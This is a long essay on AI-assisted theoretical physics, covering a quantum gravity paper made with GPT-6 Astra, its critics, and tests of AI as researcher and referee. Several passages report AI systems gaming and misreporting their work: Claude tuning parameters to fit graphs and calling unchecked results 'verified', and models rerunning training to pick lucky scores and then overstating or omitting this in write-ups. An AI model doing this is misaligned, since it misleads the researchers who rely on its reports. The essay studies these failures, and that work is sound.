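The theory is about regions called causal diamonds. Each diamond is defined by two events, one later than the other. It contains every point that light from the first event can reach and from which light can reach the second. Its boundary consists of two light cones, one spreading out from the first event and the other closing in on the second. The cones meet in a sphere that Chandrasekaran calls the corner.

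In general relativity, the geometry at a given moment has to satisfy certain equations, called constraints. Turning these into quantum equations has been a long-standing obstacle for loop quantum gravity and similar approaches. On a light cone the constraints are much simpler, and a theorist can solve them exactly along each ray of light. Chandrasekaran solves them while the theory is still classical. This leaves the distortions that gravitational waves produce along the cone and some information about the corner, and he turns only these into quantum quantities.

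Chandrasekaran then argues that gravity itself removes some of the infinities that normally ruin such theories. Gravitational waves focus the light rays that pass through them, and he keeps this effect in full instead of treating it as a series of small corrections. The function 1/(1 + Gx) shows why this can matter. It falls towards zero as x grows, but if we first expand it as 1 − Gx + G²x² and so on, every term after the first grows without limit. Similarly, he finds that a certain quantity stays finite when he includes waves of arbitrarily short wavelength, although expanding it in the strength of gravity gives infinities.

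The next step is what he calls a gravitational clock. It measures how far a light ray travels along the cone, from near the first event to the corner, on a scale set by the starting conditions. For a single ray, the reading is

u = r ∫ e^Ξ⁽ᵛ⁾ dv, with v running from ε to 1

Here r is the radius of the corner, v is the radius at each point of the ray as a fraction of r, and ε is a small starting value. Ξ(v) measures how much the waves have focused the ray up to that point, and it is never negative. Without waves the clock reading is r(1 − ε), and waves can only increase it. If we accept only states with a reading of at most ℓ, the radius cannot exceed ℓ/(1 − ε). For a round corner, the area therefore cannot exceed 4πℓ²/(1 − ε)². The limit on the reading also limits the waves inside the region.

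Chandrasekaran argues that only finitely many independent quantum states satisfy the limit. If there were infinitely many, he reasons, infinitely many of them would have corner areas within a narrow range, and the theory would then give the wrong correlations between gravitational waves on the two sides of the corner. The result would be important because black hole physics has long suggested that a bounded region holds a finite number of states, and nobody has derived this from general relativity without imposing a cut-off.

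Chandrasekaran derives the entropy of a black hole from the finite number of states, and the result agrees with the formula of Bekenstein and Hawking. He also calculates a small correction to it. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra冲刺大一统理论，比黎曼猜想更震撼！奥特曼力转* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the coefficient of this correction as 106/45, the same number Ashoke Sen had found by another method. Corrections of this type come from gravitational waves with long wavelengths, so any theory that matches general relativity at low energies should produce them. The agreement is therefore less significant than the report suggests when it presents the two methods as completely unrelated. Chandrasekaran's calculation supports the claim that his theory has the right low-energy limit, but it provides little evidence about the short distances where quantum gravity is uncertain.

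Chandrasekaran lists several open problems. He had to choose how to extend the quantum state to regions whose area varies, and does not know whether the theory allows other choices. Two versions of the theory with the same low-energy limit might predict different probabilities for the same measurement. He says that calculating how two gravitons scatter would be an important test, and leaves it to future work.

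### What the AI did, and who was behind it

The acknowledgements credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a part in "several of the calculations and proofs", over many months of back-and-forth work. This work used about 400 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), more than a thousand times the length of the paper. OpenAI supplied the computing power. The acknowledgements do not specify which calculations and proofs the model contributed to, so readers cannot tell whether the disputed steps came from the model or from Chandrasekaran.

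The title page lists Stanford as the only affiliation, but the acknowledgements thank "my OpenAI colleagues" and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, reports that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team. So when Altman shared the paper, he was promoting work that an employee had done with the company's own product. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that he was grateful to have such talented people at OpenAI who could solve such important problems. Brockman also shared the paper, describing it as a step towards a deeper understanding of the universe.

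The new paper's reception was helped by its timing, since AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Chinese headline ranked the paper above that proof. Trusting the paper because of AI's record in mathematics is an argument like Dawid's, with AI in place of physicists, and it has the same weakness. The successes in mathematics came with proofs that others could check, in many cases by computer. They show that a model can produce valid derivations, but not that it can choose the right assumptions about nature. According to the same report, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon made a similar point, saying that only part of theoretical physics allows formal verification.

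### A review by Claude

Oppenheim published *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) the day after Chandrasekaran's paper appeared. He called it a paper by a serious physicist that "doesn't even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He first objected to the method. Turning a classical theory into a quantum one is ambiguous, because the order in which quantities are multiplied matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory. Solving the constraints before quantizing, as Chandrasekaran does, may also give a different theory from imposing them afterwards. Chandrasekaran discusses both problems as open questions.

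To be more certain, Oppenheim had a group of agents running Anthropic's Claude list the known obstacles to theories of this kind and check the paper against each one. The agents found 21 obstacles.

| How the paper deals with the obstacle | Number |
|---|---|
| Solves it | 1 |
| Sidesteps it | 7 |
| Assumes it away | 6 |
| Does not mention it | 7 |

The solved obstacle was minor, and the solution was a standard trick. The table may overstate the problems, because its count gives a minor technicality the same weight as a fatal flaw, and sidestepping an obstacle can be a legitimate way to deal with it. The same agents also produced the list and did the grading. Oppenheim published the agents' work so that others could check it, and said that he had not checked every detail himself. A year earlier, he had found that an older Claude model missed Hsu's mistake. The agents had an easier kind of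 task, because they were looking for problems that physicists had already described.

Oppenheim's own criticisms were more specific. He wrote that the paper obtains the black hole entropy without counting the microscopic states that should produce it. He thought the proof that the number of these states is finite assumes its conclusion. General relativity gives the same physics in any coordinates, and he said the paper imposes this symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. He added that the argument that Einstein's equations emerge at low energies depends on an operator the paper never constructs. He also suggested some quick checks for any theory of quantum gravity.

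Oppenheim is developing a competing theory in which gravity stays classical, so he is not a neutral judge, but other critics had no such theory to defend. 凤凰网 quotes Geoff Penington of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Chandrasekaran had thanked for comments on the draft. Penington could not find any part of the basic construction that would not apply equally well to certain simpler field theories, which do not exist as complete quantum theories. If he is right, the same argument would lead to false conclusions about those simpler theories.

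A longer version of the paper contains a possible answer. It carries the same date, 23 November, but has more than 100 pages and at least 37 figures, compared with the 83 pages and 34 figures given in news reports. In this version, Chandrasekaran compares gravity with a field theory of the kind Penington had in mind. He finds that a quantity corresponding to the corner's area fluctuates without limit in the field theory, whereas in gravity the focusing of light keeps the change in the fluctuations finite. That would be a real difference if the focusing works as he says.

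### No states, or infinitely many

Christopher Mogni's *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (2026) is about focusing. It is dated 29 November, four days after the original paper appeared. Mogni says Chandrasekaran must show first that some states have a clock reading below the limit, and then that there are only finitely many of them. He argues that Chandrasekaran has shown neither.

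The objection to the first step comes from the uncertainty principle. Ξ, the focusing in the clock formula, adds up the squares of the distortions along a light ray. Chandrasekaran has to keep it from becoming negative, since the limit on the area depends on this, and so he retains the fluctuations that quantum fields have even in empty space. Mogni considers two ways of averaging the distortion over a short stretch of the ray. The uncertainty principle does not allow both averages to be small, and it forces the sum of their squares to be at least

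c / h

where h is the length of the stretch and c is a positive constant. When h is a tenth as long, this minimum is ten times as large. Ten times as many stretches also fit side by side, so the total grows a hundredfold. As the stretches shrink towards zero, Ξ grows without limit in every state, and the smallest possible clock reading eventually exceeds any limit we choose. No states are left.

Mogni proves this for weak waves on a round background of fixed area. The full theory could avoid this problem if the uncertainty disappeared at very short distances, and he leaves open whether it does. Chandrasekaran's estimate that suitable states exist does not settle the question, because he made it at a fixed, finite resolution and the problem appears only when the resolution becomes infinitely fine.

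Physicists often deal with such infinities by subtracting the contribution of empty space. But then Ξ can be negative, and the limit on the area no longer follows. Mogni shows that with a simplified clock of this kind, waves squeezed close to the corner hardly delay the light, so infinitely many independent states fit under the limit. He adds, in Chandrasekaran's favour, that the exact classical clock gives these waves unlimited readings at a fixed strength, so the full theory might exclude them.

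The second step has a gap even if the first one works. Chandrasekaran cuts the diamond at the corner and adds up the contributions from all the states there. Once the area has an upper limit, each state contributes at least a fixed amount w, so N states contribute at least N × w, and a finite sum means a finite N. But we have to know beforehand that the sum is finite, and it is finite only if N is. This is a precise version of Oppenheim's charge of circularity. Mogni thinks one independently established probability for the uncut diamond could close the gap.

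Mogni does not claim to have refuted the theory, and Chandrasekaran concedes part of the problem. In his abstract, Chandrasekaran says he shows that a diamond of limited size has finitely many states. In the discussion at the end of the longer version, he says only that he argued for this, and that one step in a fully rigorous proof about the clock "remains to be done". That step concerns how much of each state survives when the clock has to give a finite reading. The discrete areas and the black hole entropy both depend on the number of states being finite, so they are also unproved.

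### Cues, checks and promotion

The two papers carried different credibility cues, and physicists found the problems by different means.

| | Hsu's paper | Chandrasekaran's paper |
|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution | The main idea and much of the work | Several calculations and proofs |
| Author | Professor with earlier work on the subject | Stanford theorist who also works at OpenAI |
| Apparent confirmation | Peer review, and separate AI models that checked each other | Agreement with a known entropy correction |
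| Promoters | Brockman and Chen | Altman and Brockman |
| What exposed the problem | Trying the test on theories with known answers | Refining the resolution without limit, and looking for hidden assumptions |
| Critics' response | Within weeks | After one day and after four days |

The journal's referees apparently missed an error in Hsu's paper that Oppenheim found by putting simpler theories into the same equation. Their mistake is easier to understand because Oppenheim himself needed a second look to see the error. Chandrasekaran's paper had not been through peer review, and the useful check came from Mogni, who followed a single step of the argument to its limit. Neither check required an experiment. A repaired proof would show only that the theory is consistent, and physicists would still have to find out whether it describes nature.

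Promotion by an AI company is a poor guide to a paper's quality. The company profits if people believe its models can do original physics. Its executives also have a large amount of work to choose from, so they will tend to share the most impressive claims, which are also the most likely to be wrong. In the Chandrasekaran case, they shared the paper before independent physicists had time to read it closely, so the public had little besides the promotion to judge it by. The article on 凤凰网 ends with the question of whether readers believe GPT-6 or Claude.

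But promotion also attracted critics. Oppenheim wrote about Hsu's paper because it was "making the rounds", and by 28 November the Spanish blogger Wicho had written in *A pesar de lo que digan Venkatesa Chandrasekaran y GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Chandrasekaran's result rests on an unproved assumption. An ordinary paper written with AI gets neither the praise nor the scrutiny. Theorists post hundreds of papers to hep-th every month, and few of those papers can have a critic as determined as Oppenheim. These two papers became famous because of AI, so they can't show how often AI-assisted physics is wrong, and mistakes in less famous papers may take much longer to find.

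## Controlled tests of AI as an author and judge of theories

In 2026 several teams tried to measure how reliable AI is in research, instead of judging it by its best-known papers. They chose the tasks in advance and reported failures as well as successes.

### Fifty problems with known answers

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to set the hardest problems they could in their own areas of theoretical physics, each with a definite answer that nobody had published. Of the 50 problems they collected, 16 concerned gravity and cosmology, particle scattering, or holography, the study of equivalences like the one Maldacena proposed. Without AI, a leading specialist would typically need up to a day to solve one problem, and someone from a neighbouring field would need much longer.

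One problem asked for the Page time of a black string, a black hole stretched along an extra dimension. The Page time is roughly when a black hole's radiation begins to carry information back out. Suvrat Raju, one of the project's coordinators, had co-written a paper that solved a similar problem in five dimensions, but the test problem was set in four. An AI system had to find that paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them numerically and read off the Page time. This took Raju about a day. Two of the weaker systems failed because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

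| AI model | Solved with web access | Solved without it | Cost with web access, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $240 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $95 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $312 |

GPT-6 Astra's 49 answers cost about $2.33 per problem attempted. Each model tried the set only once under each condition, so small differences mean little. Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from about 90 to nearly 100 per cent.

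Several more of Astra's answers were at first marked wrong. The team took these back to the specialists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right every time. This is strong evidence that the model can now calculate better than the people who set the questions. But the team only rechecked answers that differed, so it would have missed any mistake that a specialist and the model both made. Some of the specialists had used AI to work out their solutions, which could make shared mistakes more likely.

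The one problem that no model solved was the reverse of the others. It gave a curve and asked for a differential equation that would produce it. A physicist with data but no theory faces the same kind of task, so this problem was the most like inventing a theory. But it is only one problem, and its solution depended on reading the question's terms loosely.

The other 49 were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a solver applies known techniques to a variant of a known result. The marking also considered only the final numbers. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems for AI, points out that numerical agreement does not establish that an analytical argument is valid. A correct number that nobody could have guessed is good evidence for the calculation behind it. But the gaps Mogni found in Chandrasekaran's paper were about whether certain states exist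 and whether there are finitely many of them, and a test that compares numbers would not detect gaps like these.

Success rates are much lower on questions that nobody has answered. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 82 unresolved problems from the literature of mathematics and theoretical physics. A panel of four AI models, which had no solutions to compare with, judged that it solved 14 per cent of them. Even that rate would be remarkable for unsolved problems, but the figure is only as reliable as the panel's judgement.

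Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They explain that a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it and found a version simple enough to solve. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question, and the new problems they propose dwell on details a physicist would find dull. They say they cannot quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

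### A paper written under supervision

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, had Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a whole research project and saw in detail what can go wrong before the final answer. He gave it only written instructions and never edited a file himself.

The project concerned the C-parameter, a quantity that describes the shape of the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons. At one point in its range the usual approximations produce nonsense, and Schwartz wanted a corrected prediction there. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check each step. He first gave the entire task to the leading models in a single request, and they all failed. He then had Claude break the work into 102 smaller tasks, using a plan that it and two other models had drawn up.

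Within three days Claude had produced a professional-looking 20-page draft with equations, graphs and references. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the graphs match instead of looking for the errors. In a later graph, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it made the band around the prediction too wide, then smoothed the curve. It also reported results as "verified" without checking them, and one of its verification documents contained coefficients that appeared nowhere in the paper.

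The worst mistake was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it unchanged from a different physical system. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. He needed hours to confirm the error, but Claude corrected it after a brief instruction to derive the missing piece from first principles. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but in a few cases all three had missed the same terms. Oppenheim had the same experience when he gave Hsu's paper to three models.

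The finished paper contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Schwartz thinks it would have taken three to five months without AI. This is one enthusiast's account, published on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude, although Schwartz is frank about the failures. The model Schwartz used is also a year old. Opus 5.5, a later version, solved 46 of the 50 problems in Chandra and colleagues' test without supervision. But they graded only final answers, so their test can't show whether newer models still report checks they have not made.

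Supervision mattered less in a case from early 2026, when physicists working with OpenAI studied formulas for collisions between gluons. They worked out the first few cases by hand, and the expressions quickly became more complicated. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a single formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model derived the same formula and produced a proof after about 12 hours. According to Anthropic (2026), the model contributed something the human authors had not found. The formula also had to agree with a known method that builds each collision formula from smaller ones, so its credibility did not depend on trust in the model.

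### Research without a supervisor

AI researchers have tested AI on more open-ended work in their own field, where they can at least measure whether a new method improves a model. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch AI gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

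Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain after allowing for the extra time it took, and seems to be copied from older ones. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good by luck. If someone runs a method that does nothing ten times, the best result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns at all.

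The write-ups also gave long explanations of the new mechanisms, which did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that this was not directly untrue. A reader with only the write-up would still have come away with a false belief, which the researchers corrected by examining the runs. A theory of quantum gravity has no runs to examine, so an overstated claim about one is harder to expose. Epoch AI tested one task in one field, so it is unknown how often models would overstate such a claim.

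Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used expert judgement instead of a score. They took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of AI use to answer each question and write a paper. The human researchers then reviewed the results.

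| Criterion | First AI paper | Second AI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores were clear rejections. The agents handled all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the human authors'. They dropped those directions after trying them on small or artificial data, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both stopped with more than half their budget unused. A repeat on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

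The reviewers may have been harsh because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues chose this design because the usual alternative, submitting AI papers to a conference without saying who wrote them, is unreliable. One developer submitted three AI papers to a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Such results are hard to interpret, partly because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, one committee rejected about half of those the other accepted.

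Two papers are a very small sample, and both were about AI, not physics. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about rapid AI progress, which could have affected the study. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them and published the disagreements.

### AI as a referee

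In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewing was better than the AI research. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviews raised many of the faults that human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text and continuing as before.

Other tests have found AI referees much easier to satisfy. For *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had AI write papers with fabricated results and gave them to AI referees, who accepted up to 82 per cent of them. The referees often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. At that rate, acceptance is almost no evidence that a paper is honest. Even if the same referees accepted every honest paper, their approval would multiply the odds that a paper was honest by only 1/0.82, or about 1.2.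 A reader who began by giving a paper an even chance of being honest would end at 55 per cent. This calculation uses the highest acceptance rate in the study, and the papers were written to deceive.

Like human referees, AI referees are also influenced by who wrote a paper. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Pattie Maes had a language model evaluate economics papers 27,090 times, varying the author's reputation, institution and gender. The model could distinguish papers in better journals from those in worse ones, but it favoured famous economists, prominent institutions and men. It also had difficulty telling good AI-generated papers from real ones in leading journals.

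The way a theory is written can also influence the verdict. In *AI–AI bias*, Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of products, films or scientific papers, one described by a human and the other by an AI. The models tended to choose the item described by an AI, and did so more often than people did. If this carries over to refereeing, an AI-written theory would have an advantage with an AI referee that is unrelated to its content.

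These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models do not always rate papers so favorably, judging by *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each reviewed five AI-written papers twice. Gemini's scores averaged 5.4 out of 10 and Muse's 4.1. Both rated the papers highest for correctness and lower for novelty and general interest. Two reviews by the same model usually differed by about half a point, while the two models differed by more than a point on average. On one paper, Gemini recommended minor revisions and Muse recommended major revisions or rejection. Repeating a review with the same model would therefore make its score seem more certain than it is.

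### Judging which ideas are promising

A referee who finds an error can point to it, but a judgement about which idea deserves years of work is harder to check. Physicists make this kind of judgement when they choose an untested theory. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested it with AI safety research proposals.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. From these scores, Baig and colleagues made 92 pairs in which one proposal was rated better than the other, using only judgements the researchers had made with strong confidence. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. With only 92 pairs, the model's true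 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent.

The labels in this test are researchers' opinions, so a model would lose points for correctly favoring an idea that most researchers underrated. Researchers would probably also agree less on ordinary proposals, since Baig and colleagues kept the cases where their researchers felt sure. Nobody has run the same test on theories in fundamental physics, where experts disagree more deeply about what is promising and a panel of string theorists would produce different labels from a panel of loop quantum gravity researchers.

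*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human research communities published in 2026. The models fell well short of the human communities, though they came closer to matching them at finding the directions people work on than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI saw the smallest gap between AI and human work in presentation and the largest in the expected chance of success. Good presentation is therefore a poor reason to trust an AI-written proposal. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that those ideas were weak rather than neglected. But experts may underrate unfamiliar ideas, and they only estimated each project's chance of success.

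Other fields show a similar gap between designing a study and choosing its subject. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is probably the closest of these tasks to assessing Dawid's case for string theory.

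According to analyses of "experimental research taste" cited by Hall and Myers, however, AI is already better than human experts at directing its own research, and this ability has been doubling about every three months since the end of 2025.

Training may explain why models seem better at solving problems than at choosing them. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. This works well when a computer can check the answer and poorly when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If experiments cannot test a theory, that confirmation may never come. Developers could instead train a model on experts' preferences, which would probably improve its results on tests like *TASTE*. But its judgment of string theory would then largely repeat those experts'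 opinions and add little independent evidence.

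## How AI-produced theories could distort the granting of trust

Most people who trust an untested theory have not checked it themselves. They judge it by features that used to be hard to produce without skill or a long search, and AI has made some of them easy to produce.

### Technical skill

Polished formalism once showed that an author had spent years learning a subject. A made-up example shows how AI could remove most of that evidence. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 papers are sound, and that polished formalism appears in 90 per cent of the sound papers and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. That makes 90 polished papers of each kind, so a polished paper has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If AI lets authors polish 80 per cent of the unsound papers, there are 720 polished unsound papers and still only 90 sound ones, and the chance falls to 11 per cent.

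Refereeing helps. The table assumes a referee who passes 90 per cent of sound papers and 20 per cent of unsound ones.

| Papers, out of 1,000 | Sound | Unsound | Chance that one is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, before AI | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Polished and passed by the referee, before AI | 81 | 18 | 82% |
| Polished, with AI | 90 | 720 | 11% |
| Polished and passed by the referee, with AI | 81 | 144 | 36% |

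The referee is equally competent throughout, but AI raises the number of polished papers to read from 180 to 810. If the extra work made referees careless enough to pass half of the unsound papers, the last figure would be 18 per cent. Torres (2026), in *No. 028* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, reports that arXiv's monthly submissions rose from about 9,900 in September 2016 to about 40,400 in September 2026, and that the surge has generated about 9,000 support requests.

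There is some evidence for this effect. Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose is a bad sign in AI-assisted papers, and so is promotional language. This is a larger change than in the example, where polish remains a very weak good sign.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found much less change in a broader study, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, which analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Of 14,484 common words, about 1,070 changed in frequency after 2022 in a way that suggested AI, and mathematical writing hardly changed. Papers became denser in technical terms, as they had for years. Because these results are averages over all papers, they can't show whether unsound papers have come to look more like sound ones. The data also end before the 2026 jump in hep-th submissions.

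The example also assumes that AI leaves the share of sound papers at 10 per cent. That share may rise, since the best models now calculate better than many specialists. At 40 per cent, a polished paper would have a 43 per cent chance of being sound, even with AI polishing the unsound ones. But "sound" here means only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, which may be false.

### Agreement with known results

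A new theory that reproduces a result physicists already accept has passed a check that many wrong theories would fail. The best-known case in string theory is Strominger and Vafa's count of a black hole's internal states. *Conceptual Analysis of Black Hole Entropy in String Theory* (De Haro, van Dongen and colleagues, 2019) examines why physicists immediately recognised the count as a success.

The calculation of black hole entropy is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has observed the radiation that black holes should emit, so the entropy it reproduces is itself a theoretical prediction. In *Strings, loops and others*, Rovelli called the calculation a definite success but pointed out that any theory of quantum gravity should give the same entropy if it agrees with ordinary quantum theory in curved space. *Lost Horizon?* (2022) concludes that the result is better treated as a consistency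 check than as new evidence. According to *Much ado about nothing*, loop quantum gravity and induced gravity, in which gravity is a by-product of other quantum fields, also reproduce the entropy. The result therefore cannot favour one of these incompatible theories over the others.

The evidence becomes weaker still when the author knew the target and could keep trying. Suppose a wrong theory has a 2 per cent chance of producing a known number. A theorist who tries five wrong versions has about a 10 per cent chance that at least one will match. An AI system that tries 200 has a 98 per cent chance. If the right theory always gives the number, a match multiplies the odds that the theory is right by about ten for the theorist and barely changes them for the AI system. Readers can't tell the two cases apart unless the author reports the discarded versions.

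AI systems sometimes do work this way. Claude adjusted parameters to make graphs match in Schwartz's project, and *Unsatz* (2026) found a similar habit in a controlled test. Nine language models had to work out the equations behind simulated systems by experimenting on them, and the best solved 48 of 80. Even agents that had correctly identified which parts of a system affected one another wrote inadequate equations, and accepted revisions because they reduced the error on data the agents already had. *Unsatz* recommends testing a model where it could fail, but physicists have very few places to do that for quantum gravity.

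The physics literature used to train a model probably also includes the well-known results that a new theory is expected to reproduce. Nothing suggests that Chandrasekaran tuned his theory to the known entropy correction, but the number was available to him and to GPT-6 Astra throughout their months of work.

### A lack of rivals

According to Dawid's no-alternatives theorem, a failed search for rival theories supports a theory, though only very slightly if the search was narrow. AI could make the search broader or narrower.

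Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, tested this with puzzles for which they could list every valid answer. In one, a model had to propose all the causal diagrams that would explain a set of experimental results. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and other models of that time often gave valid answers, but as the number of possible answers grew, they increasingly repeated themselves. The reason is easy to state. Suppose a model makes N valid proposals, and a share α of them falls on K favourites. The expected number of different answers is then at most

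K + N(1 − α)

If there are 1,000 valid explanations and 99 per cent of a model's proposals go to the same ten, 1,000 proposals will include at most 20 different explanations on average, though to an observer the search would look thorough. Forcing the model to spread its proposals helped only partly.

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found a similar narrowness in realistic conditions. For each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, they identified a handful of earlier papers that had probably inspired it. They then gave nine models the titles and summaries of these papers and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas started from the need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12 per cent of the human ideas. Part of this difference may come from the instructions,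 which told the models to look for gaps across the papers. The human ideas had also survived peer review, and the models' ideas were first attempts.

AI can also be built to simulate where human scientists are likely to look and then search elsewhere. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) describes systems of this kind that identified possibilities people would otherwise have reached much later. AI now also makes it easy to produce many theories. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) presents a system that wrote 2,856 theories about AI and language processing from 13,744 papers. Its developers say testing thousands of theories with new experiments is infeasible, and because the system works from published evidence, it is likely to stay close to existing ideas.

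Physicists would have good reason to be less confident in string theory if an AI system found a serious rival, and some reason to be more confident if a search designed for breadth found none. But it is hard to know how broad a search was. *HypoSpace* could measure coverage because it had a complete list of answers, and nobody has such a list for quantum gravity.

### Names and sponsors

Physicists who sign a paper risk a reputation built on their earlier work. Their names therefore helped readers judge whether to trust a paper, as long as physicists could sign only about as much work as they could check. AI makes it easier to sign more than that, and an author's record may be a better guide to the author's judgement than to the model's.

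The 2026 paper on gluon collisions shows how much prestige a single AI result can attract. Its co-authors included Strominger and Kevin Weil, a vice president of OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), included praise from Nima Arkani-Hamed, one of the most prominent theorists in the field, and from Nathaniel Craig, who called the paper "journal-level research". Because a company chooses which opinions to print, the praise is weak evidence of what physicists in general think.

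In this case the physicists had done the checking that readers would expect from their names. According to Harvard's news site (2026), they spent a week taking the solution apart and checking the calculations by hand. They could do this because the formula had to satisfy known equations. The same names on a proposal about quantum gravity would probably impress readers as much, but no equation could confirm its assumptions about nature. Referees in Huber and colleagues' experiment rated an identical paper far more favorably when a laureate's name was on it, so borrowed prestige may have a large effect.

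AI companies also support individual physicists. Kagan-Kans reports that OpenAI, which likes to see physicists using its models, gives Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin an expensive ChatGPT subscription for free. The arrangement is not secret, and Karch's experience of the models is valuable because he uses them constantly. Research on gifts in other fields gives some reason to ask whether free access makes physicists judge AI results more generously, though the answer is uncertain. Readers at least need to know about the arrangement.

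### Agreement among models

When several experts reach the same conclusion separately, their agreement is strong evidence because they would tend to make different mistakes. AI models often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. To measure how much information the panel really contained, Kohli used the formula

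n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges, φ is the average correlation between their errors, and n is the number of independent judges that would be equally informative. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For human panels, n was between 4.0 and 5.8 across three sets of questions. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

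The questions were ambiguous, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of the question. But other tests also found that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback as causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, so improving the models may not solve the problem.

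Discussion does not make models independent either. In *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026), groups of AI agents became less diverse as they interacted, and the effect on accuracy depended on whose views the network amplified.

Hsu argued that using separate models to propose and verify steps gives more reliable results than asking one model once. That is probably true on average, but GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max all helped to look for errors in his paper, and it still contained a test for the wrong property.

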